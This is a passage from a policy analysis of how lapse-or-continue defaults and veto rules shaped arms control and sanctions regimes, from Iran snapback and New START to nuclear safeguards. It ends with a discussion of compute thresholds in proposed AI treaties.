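The E3 answered on 20 November that they had followed the procedure "to the letter". The G7 foreign ministers, including the American one, had welcomed the sanctions' return. UN officials also treat the sanctions as back in force. The UN's political affairs chief told the Security Council that they had been "re-applied on 27 September", and that this had involved reinstating the sanctions committee's website and its list of targets (DiCarlo, 2025, *USG DiCarlo briefs Security Council on Iran sanctions snapback*).

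The disagreement depends on whether the 28 August complaint was valid. If it was, the sanctions returned in September, and paragraph 9 stopped the resolution from ending in October. Otherwise, the sanctions did not return and the resolution ended in October as scheduled.

The text of Resolution 2231 favours the E3. Iran's objection that there was no consensus is weak, because the negotiators designed snapback to work without consensus. Paragraph 11 requires only that a participant state notify the Council of an issue that it "believes constitutes significant non-performance". The resolution does not make this right depend on the complaining state's own record, and paragraph 10 merely "encourages" the parties to use the deal's dispute procedures. Russia's argument is harder to dismiss because it relies on a general principle of law, but the resolution does not designate anyone to rule on it.

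As a result, governments disagree about Iran's nuclear obligations as well as sanctions. Iran and Russia hold that the special limits on Iran's nuclear programme also ended in October 2025, including those that the JCPOA had set until 2031 or later, and that Iran now has only the duties of an ordinary NPT member. The E3 hold that the restored resolutions require Iran to suspend enrichment entirely, which is much stricter than the JCPOA.

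### What leverage remained

The E3 could now offer to lift the sanctions. Their right to reimpose them had been about to expire, but the sanctions themselves could last indefinitely, because lifting them takes a new Security Council resolution, which France, the United Kingdom or the United States could veto. Russia's foreign ministry complained that the old resolutions now had no agreed objectives, time limit or mechanism for lifting them.

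Davenport expected the restored UN sanctions to have little economic effect, because the American sanctions of 2018 had already ended nearly all the trade that the deal allowed. The restored measures also ban arms sales, missile and drone transfers, and help for Iran's nuclear programme, and they make it illegal for Iran to supply drones to Russia. But the Security Council relies on governments to enforce its sanctions, and Russia rejects these. Russia told the UN that there was no basis for re-establishing the committee that used to oversee them, according to the United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2025). Its new partnership treaty with Iran took effect on 2 October, days after the sanctions returned.

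Snapback did not bring inspectors back either. Iran responded by moving to suspend the Cairo agreement, and later accused the E3 of having wrecked it. As of 18 October, the IAEA had no information on the state of Iran's enriched uranium. It had known little more before snapback, so the E3 mainly lost the prospect of better access. Iran had also threatened to leave the NPT, but in mid-2026 Davenport still described it as legally bound by its inspection agreement.

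The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, five months after the sanctions returned. Davenport had warned in August 2025 that snapback could put Washington and Tehran "back on the path to conflict", but her later account of the war does not connect the attack with snapback. The three countries had also fought in June 2025, before anyone triggered snapback, so the timing is poor evidence that it caused the second war.

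In the June 2026 memorandum, which was part of the attempt to end the war, Washington promised Iran relief that included lifting UN sanctions. Iran signed the memorandum even though it says those sanctions do not exist. Washington could not have lifted them alone, because France and the United Kingdom, which did not sign the memorandum, could each have vetoed the necessary resolution.

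## Who must act for a right to continue

The E3's right to trigger snapback was due to lapse unless the Security Council voted to extend it, and any permanent member could veto an extension. But the UN sanctions that snapback restored continue until the Council votes to lift them, which any permanent member can also veto.

Negotiators therefore choose a default rule as well as a date. Anyone who can block a decision can end a right that lapses unless the parties renew it, or keep one that continues unless the parties end it. The voting rule determines who can block. In the Security Council, each of the five permanent members can block a decision alone, and so can any seven members together. In a treaty between two states, either can block an extension. No single state can block a decision that a large membership makes by majority vote.

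The more often a mandate must be renewed, the more chances there are to block it. Suppose each of the five permanent members has a 1 percent chance of vetoing any given renewal, independently of the others. The mandate then has about a 95 percent chance of getting through one renewal, but only about a 50 percent chance of getting through 14 in a row.

### The North Korea panel

The Council first imposed sanctions on North Korea in 2006, after the country's first nuclear test, and gave them no end date. In 2009 it created the Panel of Experts to investigate violations, but the panel's mandate ended each year unless the Council renewed it, according to Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*. The Council renewed it 14 times, with Russia's agreement.

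In March 2024 the United States proposed a fifteenth renewal of the panel's mandate, to 30 April 2025. The Council postponed the vote from 22 to 28 March for more negotiation, which apparently produced no revised text, according to Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea): Vote on Panel of Experts Mandate Renewal* (2024). Thirteen members voted in favour, China abstained and Russia vetoed the draft. The mandate expired at the end of April, but the sanctions stayed in force, as Lederer (2024) reported for the Associated Press.

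Western governments accused Russia of vetoing the panel's renewal to protect its purchases of North Korean weapons for the war in Ukraine. Those purchases violated the sanctions that the panel monitored. Five governments called the veto an attempt to "silence" independent investigations in their *Joint Statement Following Russia's Veto of the Mandate Renewal* (Permanent Mission of Japan to the UN, 2024). Russia had also wanted the sanctions to require annual renewal, which would have let it end them with a veto, as it ended the panel.

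Russia and China had circulated draft resolutions to ease the sanctions in 2019 and 2021 but never brought them to a vote, and the United States could have vetoed them. So Russia could end the monitoring by itself but not the sanctions. This is the clearest evidence that it matters whether a measure lapses or continues when the Council doesn't act, because the target, the Council and the dispute among the great powers were the same in both cases.

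CSIS's *Russia’s Veto* describes the veto as arguably the third step in a systematic Russian effort to undermine the sanctions on North Korea. Green, Gowan and Ungar (2024), in *Plugging a New Gap in Monitoring Sanctions on North Korea*, add that it complicated efforts to contain North Korea's nuclear and missile programmes. In October 2024 eleven governments, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team outside the UN. Its first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia. Russia cannot veto the new team, but it can dismiss the team's findings more easily than the UN panel's, because the panel included Russian and Chinese experts while the team consists only of the United States and its allies and partners.

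### The Syria investigation

In August 2015, the Council set up a joint investigation with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to identify who was using chemical weapons in Syria. Russia, the Syrian government's ally, voted for it. The mandate lasted a year, and in November 2016 the Council extended it for another year.

The investigators blamed Syrian government forces for several chlorine attacks and Islamic State for attacks with mustard agent. On 24 October 2017 Russia vetoed extending the investigation for another year. Two days later the investigators reported that the Syrian government was responsible for the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun that April. The investigation ended after Russia vetoed another draft on 16 November and, the next day, a Japanese proposal for a 30-day extension.

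Russia supported renewal under a rival draft from Bolivia, which would have changed how the investigators worked, but only four members voted for it. As in the two failed votes on extending Iran's sanctions relief in 2025, each side preferred no extension to the other's version. Automatic expiry favours the side that minds it less, which here was Russia, the ally of the government under investigation.

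Those who wanted the investigation back turned to the OPCW, where no state has a veto. In June 2018 its member states voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation itself identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. The decision needed two-thirds of the votes cast, so Russia, which opposed it, could not block it alone. The OPCW's new team has since attributed several attacks to the Syrian air force, including the 2018 attack on Douma.

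### New START

New START, the 2010 treaty on American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and allowed 18 inspections a year. Article XIV, printed in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *New START Treaty*, set a ten-year term and let the parties extend it by "no more than five years". They did so in February 2021, two days before it was due to expire (Reif and Bugos, *U.S., Russia Extend New START for Five Years*, 2021).

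Article XIV of New START does not explicitly limit the parties to one extension, but TASS, the Russian state news agency, describes it as allowing a "single" extension. On that reading, a longer term required an amendment, which Article XV made subject to the same procedure as the treaty itself. In the United States, that meant the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, so 34 senators could also have blocked an extension by 2026, whereas in 2021 only the two governments had to agree.

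Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023. On 22 September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to the treaty's central limits for a year after it expired, though the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that the offer did not include verification. President Trump called it a "good idea" but gave no formal answer, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Trump did not have to do anything to let it lapse, whereas withdrawing would have required him to give three months' notice and name "extraordinary events" that jeopardised American interests.

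Trump said he wanted a "new, improved, and modernized" treaty. According to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026), American officials wanted it to cover all Russian nuclear weapons, including shorter-range ones, and to address China's growing arsenal. Russian and American negotiators reportedly discussed an informal six-month understanding in Abu Dhabi, but only Moscow confirmed this.

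Six days after the expiry, Russian Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov said Russia would respect the old limits "only as long as" the United States did. The promise continues by default, but either side can end it at any time. Neither can properly check the other's forces. The last force totals they exchanged are from September 2022, when the United States had 659 deployed missiles and bombers and Russia had 540. American officials thought Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024.

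Inspections are especially hard to replace with informal pledges. When New START's predecessor was about to expire in 2009, the White House suggested that both sides promise to stay within the old limits. Russia refused, partly because it could admit American inspectors only under a ratified treaty, according to Lewis (2026) in *The 700 Club*.

Six months after New START expired, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Washington and Moscow were not holding talks on a successor. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a "dialogue on reducing nuclear risks", without a time frame. Their statement set out no steps towards limits. But Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts first,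 according to Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

Lewis suggests that each of the three countries pledge to stay at or below 700 deployed missiles and bombers for as long as the others do. He estimates that China has about 492, so nobody would have to dismantle anything, and satellites could count the missiles and bombers. But the pledge would not limit warheads, and China could keep building towards parity.

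### Iraq and the reverse veto

The UN Security Council banned nearly all trade with Iraq on 6 August 1990, four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait, and set no end date. Iraqi forces were out of Kuwait by the end of February 1991. In April the Council kept the sanctions and attached new conditions, mainly that Iraq give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. The ban on buying Iraqi oil was to end once the Council agreed that Iraq had done so.

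That agreement required a vote, so the United States or the United Kingdom could keep the sanctions in place whatever the inspectors found. In 1997 the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, said the United States did not accept that the sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. Meanwhile ordinary Iraqis suffered severely, and France, Russia and China came to favour easing the embargo. The Council lifted it only in May 2003, after an American-led invasion removed the Iraqi government.

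The legal scholar David Caron described the problem in a 1993 article on the Security Council's legitimacy. He used the term "reverse veto" for a permanent member's power to stop the Council from ending an action it has already started. A member that votes for open-ended sanctions therefore lets any permanent member keep them in place indefinitely. If it foresees this, it may vote against sanctions that it would have supported for a year.

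Caron suggested that the Council could write a special voting rule into the original resolution so that one permanent member could not prevent the measures from ending. The Council does not usually do this, though snapback shows that it can change the effect of a veto when its members want to.

The Security Council turned to time limits instead. In May 2000 it imposed a 12-month arms embargo on Ethiopia and Eritrea, which it let lapse after the two countries had made peace. Two months after imposing the embargo, it banned trade in uncertified diamonds from Sierra Leone for 18 months. It renewed that ban twice and let it end in June 2003. Letting the sanctions lapse worked well in both cases because no permanent member badly wanted them to continue.

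A time limit takes away a permanent member's power to keep sanctions in place by vetoing their removal, but lets it end them by vetoing their renewal. If the Iraq embargo had required annual renewal, Russia could have ended it in the 1990s, even if Iraq had still been hiding weapons. The Council also never gave up open-ended sanctions. Those it imposed on North Korea and Iran in 2006 had no end date, perhaps because the United States had seen how useful it was to be able to block the lifting of sanctions.

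### The Washington Naval Treaty

A limit that continues by default can still be easy to end. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the battleships and aircraft carriers of the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy. Japan accepted three tons of battleships for every five allowed to the United States or Britain.

Under Article XXIII, in the text held by the National Library of New Zealand, the treaty lasted until 31 December 1936 and would continue after that unless a party had given notice two years before that date. A later notice would have ended the treaty two years after it was given. One party's notice ended the treaty for all five, and the others could not block it.

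Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline for ending the Washington Naval Treaty in 1936. The notice, reprinted in *Chronik der Staatsverträge* (1935), says that the treaty "will accordingly cease to be in force" after that year. In *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito explained that Japan wanted to abolish the ratio system and considered the treaty's continuation "inadmissible".

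Japan's deadline put much less pressure on it than the October 2025 deadline put on the E3. If Japan had waited until the end of January 1935, the treaty would have bound it for one extra month, whereas the E3 would have lost snapback altogether if they had missed their deadline. A right to end an agreement creates little pressure to act by a given date if using it later only delays the ending.

The Americans did not dispute Japan's right to leave. Secretary of State Cordell Hull said, "Any nation has the right not to renew a treaty" (Hull 1934, *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*), although the treaty would have renewed itself if Japan had stayed silent. The State Department also observed in a telegram that Japan had a legal right to leave, whereas it had violated the Nine-Power Treaty on China.

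The two years of notice gave the other parties time to negotiate, but the limits still lapsed. Japan walked out of a conference in London in January 1936. Two months later Britain, France and the United States signed a new treaty that limited the size and guns of warships but no longer their total tonnage. It was to last until the end of 1942, with talks on a successor due to start in late 1940, by which time Britain had been at war for a year.

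### The choice over the NPT in 1995

The negotiators of the NPT postponed deciding whether the treaty would continue or lapse by default. It took effect in 1970, and after 25 years its members were to decide by majority whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. The text did not give them the option of ending it or say what would happen if they failed to decide.

At the 1995 conference in New York, Indonesia and other non-aligned states proposed extending the Non-Proliferation Treaty for rolling periods of 25 years. A new period would have begun automatically unless a majority of the parties decided otherwise. Canada led the proposal for indefinite extension, which more than 100 of the 178 parties sponsored. With a majority certain, the conference adopted that proposal without a vote on 11 May.

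Supporters of indefinite extension had a strong security argument, because a state gives up nuclear weapons more readily if it expects its neighbours to stay bound. A known end date would have given all of them reason to prepare for a lapse. A series of short extensions would also have reopened the treaty at times nobody could choose, including some when relations between the great powers were much worse than in 1995. Any member can still withdraw on three months' notice, as North Korea announced it was doing in 2003, but it has to act alone and explain its decision.

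Critics replied that the states without nuclear weapons had given up their best means of pressing the five nuclear powers for disarmament, which the treaty obliges those powers to negotiate. The nuclear powers did make some concessions in return for the extension. The conference agreed to strengthen the five-yearly reviews, set disarmament goals that included a nuclear test ban by 1996, and called for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

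Much of this never happened. States signed the test ban in 1996, but it has not entered into force. Negotiations on a ban on producing material for bombs have not got going, and a conference on the Middle East planned for 2012 did not take place that year. The critics can fairly say that the nuclear powers got a permanent treaty at once in return for promises they could later neglect.

But the lost leverage was weaker than this suggests. South Korea, for example, could have used it only by threatening to release North Korea and Japan from their promises too. Countries that fear their neighbours' bombs more than American or Russian ones could not easily make that threat believable. The Indonesian proposal best supports the critics' argument, because it would have given the non-nuclear states another chance to bargain in 2020 without allowing any single government to end the treaty by blocking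 a decision.

### Comparing the defaults

These cases are a poor sample for estimating how often each default fails. They are well known because something dramatic happened, whereas the Council renews many mandates every year with little notice. Relations between the great powers also differed, since the NPT was extended at an unusually cooperative time and New START expired during the war in Ukraine. A permanent term might not have saved New START, because the United States left the INF Treaty in 2019 even though that treaty's ban had no end date.

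| Case | Default | Who could block a change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea panel | Lapse each year | Any permanent member could block renewal | Ended in April 2024 |
| North Korea sanctions | Continue | Any permanent member could block removal | Outlasted the panel |
| Syria investigation | Lapse | Any permanent member could block renewal | Ended in November 2017 |
| New START | Lapse | Either party could block extension | Extended in 2021, expired in February 2026 |
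| Iraq trade embargo | Continue | Any permanent member could block removal | Lasted until May 2003 |
| Washington Naval Treaty | Continue after 1936 | Nobody could block termination | Ended in December 1936 after Japan's notice |
| NPT | Left to a majority decision in 1995 | No single state | Extended indefinitely |

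## Inspection rights that end early and duties that outlive an agreement

The INF Treaty's ban on ground-launched missiles continued until a party withdrew, but the regular inspections to verify it ended after 13 years. Under nuclear trade agreements, inspections often continue after the agreement expires, for as long as the traded fuel exists.

### How the INF Treaty lost its inspectors

The INF Treaty took effect on 1 June 1988. Article XI, in the text at the Reagan Library, gave each side two kinds of regular inspection. Inspectors could visit listed missile bases and support sites at short notice. They could also be stationed continuously at one missile plant in each country, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah, to check what came out of its gates.

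The text gives no reason for the 13 years, but one can be inferred from its timetable. Each side had three years to destroy its missiles, and the inspection quota was highest in those years. For the next ten, inspectors could check that neither side was bringing missiles back. By then, many of the places they visited were former missile sites, because the treaty required both sides to close their bases. The United States also had a reason to accept an end date, since it had to admit inspectors too. In 1987 it had dropped its proposal for short-notice inspections of any suspect site, after the Soviet Union became more receptive to the idea and American officials had to consider the prospect of Soviet inspectors in sensitive American plants.

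The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles. The Acronym Institute counts 1,391 inspections between 1988 and 2001, 851 of them by Americans. In December 2000 the United States, Russia and three other former Soviet states signed procedures for ending the plant monitoring. The monitoring ended at midnight on 31 May 2001, according to FAS's *U.S.-Russia Sign Agreement To End Medium-Range Missile Inspections* (2000). Extending the inspections by amendment would have required both sides to ratify the change, as they had the treaty.

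Some monitoring had no end date. Each side still had to update its data every six months, though both had already destroyed the missiles the data described. Each could monitor the other by satellite, and neither could interfere with the other's satellites or hide missiles from them. Either side could call a meeting of the Special Verification Commission, a joint body that handled questions about compliance. The Russian inspectors left Magna, but the Americans stayed at Votkinsk because START, the 1991 treaty on long-range weapons, gave them a separate right to be there. The Arms Control Association reported at the time that Russia had the same option in the United States but had not used it.

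The INF negotiators had also tried to cover the period before START. Up to six times a year, either side could ask the other to open the shelters at a base for mobile long-range missiles and leave the missiles in view of satellites for several hours. This right was to last until a treaty on long-range weapons took effect, but for no more than three years. It expired in June 1991, three and a half years before START took effect in December 1994.

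### The dispute over the 9M729

In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned ground-launched cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. Russia replied that the missile could not fly 500 kilometres, the shortest range the ban covered.

Two rules in Article VII made the accusation hard to prove in public. The first defines a cruise missile's range as the distance it could fly before running out of fuel, however far it has actually flown. The second allows a state to test a missile from a fixed land launcher if the missile is not meant for use on the ground. In November 2018 Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, said Russia had exploited this exception by flying the 9M729 well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, and then less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Either series of tests could have been lawful alone, so the accusation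 depended on showing that both used the same missile. The US government did not publish the intelligence that would have shown this.

In January 2019 Russia displayed a launcher and a missile canister near Moscow and said the missile's range was 480 kilometres. American officials stayed away, arguing that a static display could not show how far the missile flew. President Trump had already announced that the United States would leave the INF Treaty. The United States gave formal notice on 2 February, and the treaty lapsed six months later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019).

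Keeping the old inspections would probably not have settled the dispute over the range of Russia's new cruise missile. The short-notice visits excluded missile production plants and covered only sites on the treaty's list, and Russia could have based the missile at a site that was never listed. The permanent monitors at Votkinsk were watching for ballistic missiles. Inspectors who did find one of the cruise missiles could have counted and photographed it, but to estimate its range they would have needed to examine the fuel tank and engine or see the flight data.

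There were obstacles besides a lack of evidence. The United States was already convinced, and its NATO allies endorsed the finding in December 2018 without any inspections. The Special Verification Commission could still have agreed on new measures, since its mandate had no end date, but it met over the dispute in 2016 and 2017 without resolving it. Chekov (2024), in *Five Years without the INF Treaty*, also lists the treaty's bilateral nature and limited scope among its controversial aspects, and more inspections would have changed neither.

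The best case for longer inspections is that they might have deterred Russia or exposed the 9M729 missile earlier. Russia would have had to keep the missile away from every listed site, and regular visits might have given the two governments a less public way to raise suspicions. But a state willing to disguise its flight tests could probably have kept the missile away from those sites.

### Fourteen months without START

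START expired on 5 December 2009, and its successor, New START, took effect on 5 February 2011. The two governments could have extended START by five years but chose to negotiate a replacement, which they did not sign until April 2010. The US Senate approved it that December.

When START expired, American inspectors left the missile plant at Votkinsk, where they had been since 1988. Both sides also lost the right to short-notice inspections, including checks of how many warheads a missile carried. The regular exchange of data on each side's forces stopped, and so did the duty to share telemetry, the measurements a missile transmits during a test flight. Each side could still count the other's silos and submarines by satellite, but not the warheads on each missile.

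After START expired, the 2002 Moscow Treaty still required each side to reduce its deployed warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 by the end of 2012. But that treaty had no inspections of its own, and American officials had relied on START's to follow Russia's progress, so they lost their means of checking it. START's own limits had lapsed as well, which left Russia little to cheat on during those months. The main harm was that each side knew less about the other.

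Inspections could resume only 60 days after New START took effect, which left a gap of about 16 months. The new treaty did not restore all of the old monitoring. Russia only had to give 48 hours' notice before a new missile left Votkinsk, and the two sides exchanged telemetry on at most five flights a year. Moscow had disliked the permanent monitoring, which by then took place only in Russia, and once the right to it had lapsed, Washington would have had to bargain for it again.

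### Duties that follow the fuel

American law takes the opposite approach to nuclear exports. Before the United States can sell another country a reactor or its fuel, the two governments need a 123 agreement, named after Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act. Most such agreements run for 30 years. Ukraine's expires in May 2029 and Kazakhstan's in November 2029, and neither specifies any renewal terms, according to a table in *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026).

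Since 1978 the law has required a buyer with no recognised right to nuclear weapons to guarantee permanent safeguards on everything it receives. Safeguards are the inspections and accounting the IAEA uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Kerr and Nikitin list the other guarantees. The buyer needs American consent to enrich the material, pass it to another country, or reprocess it, which means extracting plutonium from used fuel. If the buyer tests a nuclear device or ends its IAEA safeguards, the United States can demand back everything it supplied and any plutonium made with it.

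The agreements usually have a survival clause that keeps these duties in force. Article 16 of the US–India agreement, which took effect in December 2008 for 40 years, is typical. It applies whether the agreement expires, the parties end it, or one of them withdraws. The articles on reprocessing, storage, physical security, peaceful use and safeguards then continue for as long as supplied material or equipment remains in the country or under its control. The duties on nuclear material can also end if both governments agree that the material can no longer be used for anything safeguards are meant to prevent. If either side left in 2030, trade under the agreement would stop, but the duties would still apply to fuel already in India.

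The IAEA adopted a similar rule for its own agreements in 1973, in board document GOV/1621. The rule covers agreements for particular supplied items, which the agency now uses mainly for countries outside the NPT. IAEA's *Modalities of Application of Agency Safeguards in the Middle East* (1989) summarises the board's decision that the length of an agreement should depend on how long the state actually uses the items. The board also decided that, even after the agreement ends, the rights and duties should continue to apply to supplied nuclear material, and to material made with it, until the agency ends safeguards on that material.

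The duty also passes to later generations of material. If a reactor burns supplied uranium, the plutonium in the used fuel is under safeguards, and so is any new plutonium made by using that plutonium in a second reactor. IAEA's *Agreement between the Government of India and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2009), which cites GOV/1621, sets out how material can leave safeguards. India can return it to the supplier under certain conditions, or the IAEA can find that it has been used up, diluted beyond use or cannot practically be recovered. India can also substitute an equivalent amount of the same element, so the duty follows a quantity of material more than the particular atoms supplied.

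### The same fuel under two clauses

India's Tarapur power station, near Mumbai, has been subject to both the older and the newer kind of clause. The United States supplied the station's two reactors and their fuel under a 30-year agreement that took effect in October 1963. The IAEA took over the inspections in 1971. Under section 27 of the IAEA's *The Text of the Safeguards Agreement Relating to the Bilateral Agreement* (1971), the inspections would last as long as the US–India agreement, but any party could end them sooner on six months' notice. India also guaranteed in the 1963 agreement that it would not use the supplied material for weapons, but the text does not specify whether that promise outlasts the 30 years.

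India argued that it did not. On this view, from 1993 India could extract the plutonium in Tarapur's used fuel and use it for any purpose, including weapons. Wisconsin Project's *Tarapur* (1984), a legal brief, argued that India was wrong and that announcing such a plan was already a breach. It urged Washington to respond at once, because Washington would lose its best remedy, cutting off fuel deliveries, when the agreement expired in 1993. The E3 faced similar pressure in 2025 to use a remedy before losing it, though the American government still had nine years left and did not follow the advice.

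France had meanwhile taken over the fuel deliveries, and as the end date approached, it announced that it would stop them. An analyst at an Indian defence institute said India should "exercise its freedom to do what it likes with the spent fuel", according to India Environment Portal's *France stops supply of uranium*.

India chose to keep the inspectors. It exchanged letters with the IAEA on 1 October and 1 December 1993 that continued the safeguards, and a new agreement took effect on 1 March 1994. A likely reason is that Tarapur needed a new foreign fuel supplier, and suppliers wanted safeguards. China began sending fuel in 1995.

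Section 29 of the IAEA's *Agreement with the Government of India for the Application of Safeguards* (1994) contains no end date and no right to withdraw by giving notice. The agreement lasts until safeguards have ended on every item in its inventory, or until India and the agency agree to end it. The inventory includes all the nuclear material covered by the old safeguards and anything made from it. India can send material abroad only after the IAEA has confirmed that it can apply safeguards there. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so India cannot get out of the agreement just by waiting for the material to decay.

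The 1994 agreement is narrower in one respect, because it covers a facility only while that facility holds or uses safeguarded material, whereas the 1971 list included the two reactors themselves.

### Why some rights last longer

| Arrangement | What the right depends on | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| INF inspections | A fixed term | May 2001, 18 years before the ban |
| START inspections | The treaty | December 2009, with the treaty |
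| Ordinary NPT safeguards | NPT membership | When the state leaves the NPT |
| Tarapur safeguards, 1971 | The US–India agreement | With that agreement, or on six months' notice |
| Tarapur safeguards, 1994 | The material | When safeguards have ended on all of it, or by mutual consent |
| Safeguards under US agreements since 1978 | The material and equipment | When they leave the buyer's control or, for material, become unusable |

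A supplier can ask for a lasting duty while it still has something the buyer wants. Once the fuel has arrived, the buyer has what it bargained for and cannot easily argue that its promise about that fuel ended when sales stopped. In an arms agreement, each government accepts limits and inspections in return for what the other continues to do, so if one side stops, the other loses its reason to continue. The JCPOA's 20- and 25-year monitoring terms were longer than its other limits but depended on the same bargain. Iran stopped the monitoring in February 2021, almost 15 years before the 20-year term was due to end.

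Negotiators could write a survival clause into an arms treaty, and the INF Treaty could legally have had permanent inspections. But a government that leaves a treaty to build missiles is unlikely to keep admitting inspectors to count them. Inspectors checking supplied items also know what quantity to look for and where. Iran, by contrast, built its own centrifuges, so no supplier could demand them back.

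Transferred knowledge is harder to track than nuclear fuel. American law applies the same conditions to any plant or material that a buyer produces with sensitive nuclear technology from the United States. Enforcing this requires showing that a new plant came from the supplied designs and not from the buyer's own work. Enforcing duties on states that leave an AI agreement would raise the same problem early, because software is so easy to copy.

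### Duties without access or enforcement

In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes and that used American heavy water. India's promise of peaceful use was still in force, but the IAEA was not inspecting the reactor, and India called the explosion peaceful. In February 1975 the IAEA's director general told its board that a promise of no military use also ruled out nuclear explosives of any kind. Many later agreements explicitly banned such explosives.

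North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in December 2002. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the NPT the next day. It claimed that it had already served almost all of the required three months' notice before suspending an earlier withdrawal. A month later the IAEA's board declared it "in further non-compliance" with its safeguards agreement, according to *UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2011). North Korea also had an older agreement, from 1977, covering a Soviet-supplied research reactor, but neither agreement got inspectors back in. They returned from 2007 to 2009 under a new political deal and had to leave when it collapsed.

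Ordinary NPT safeguards end when a state leaves the treaty, so other governments tried to make more duties outlast a withdrawal. In 2005 the European Union proposed that everything a member had developed for peaceful purposes, including what it had built itself, should stay under safeguards after it left. The UN Security Council's Resolution 1887 of 2009 is narrower. According to the Arms Control Association's *Securing Irreversible IAEA Safeguards to Close the Next NPT Loophole*, it urges exporting states to require that safeguards on what they sell continue if the buyer ends its IAEA agreement. An exporter can make that a condition of sale, but it can't impose the same condition on a plant that a country built alone.

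The holder of a surviving right must also be willing to use it. American law requires an end to nuclear exports if a state without a recognised right to nuclear weapons tests a nuclear device or breaks its safeguards agreement. But the president can waive this requirement on national security grounds unless Congress passes a resolution against the waiver. The right to demand material back is even harder to use, because used fuel is heavy and intensely radioactive, and nobody can ship it out of a country without the government's cooperation.

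Tarapur shows that a state may respect a right it disputes. By 2010, American-origin used fuel had been building up there for nearly 40 years, according to Chellaney (2010) in *Full official text and key features of U.S.-India reprocessing agreement*. India had claimed since the 1980s that it could reprocess this fuel, but in 2010 it accepted an agreement that allowed it to do so only in two new plants, under IAEA safeguards. In return it got advance consent, which Washington had previously given only to Japan and the European nuclear community, as Harvey notes in *The U.S.-India Reprocessing Agreement and Its Implications*. India had something to lose by ignoring the American claim because it wanted foreign reactors and fuel. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* found that India had not yet built either plant.

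## What rapid technical change does to a fixed limit on AI

The safeguards at Tarapur can last as long as the fuel because the amount of plutonium a bomb needs hardly changes over decades. The computing needed to train an AI system changes every year, and as it falls, governments could comply fully with a fixed limit on AI training and still end up with the systems they meant to prevent.

The best-developed proposals use a training compute threshold, which limits the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a developer may use to train a model. Inspectors can estimate that number from chips and running time, whereas nobody has a reliable test for how dangerous a model will be. But the number is only a proxy for what the model can do, because better algorithms and training data produce a more capable model from the same number of operations. The JCPOA's negotiators faced a similar problem with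 centrifuges, and restricted which types Iran could run as well as how many.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe. Its draft treaty, set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. States would also have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into a monitored facility. The ban is strict by current standards, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

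### How fast the compute requirement falls

The MIRI draft assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, a figure from a 2024 study of language models. Several newer estimates are higher and vary widely.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 benchmarks. They then looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. Within each family Meta had used one training recipe at several sizes, so the differences show how much capability extra compute buys by itself. They credited the rest of the improvement in leading models to better algorithms and data. On their scale, that improvement came to 0.297 units a year, and multiplying compute by e (about 2.7) was worth 0.168 units:

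yearly fall in compute needed = e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6-fold

The weak point is the 0.168 figure. The Llama 2 models alone give a fourfold fall, the Llama 3.1 models alone give a twentyfold fall, and the full range runs from no fall to a fiftyfold fall.

*The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 article from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. This guess includes post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant.

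The highest estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks the model that has reached each level of capability with the least compute so far. A few models can determine the slope of each trend line, and Epoch AI lists the author's overall guess as twentyfold. At the low end, Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, combines four estimates into a rate of about 2.5-fold, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. That figure is mainly about the compute needed to run a model, so it is only a rough guide to training.

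### A worked example

If the compute requirement falls by a factor g each year, a run at the ban line after t years matches a run g^t times larger at signing. The ban line is 100 times the monitoring line, so a run that needed 10^24 FLOP at signing needs only 10^22 after

ln(100) / ln(g) years

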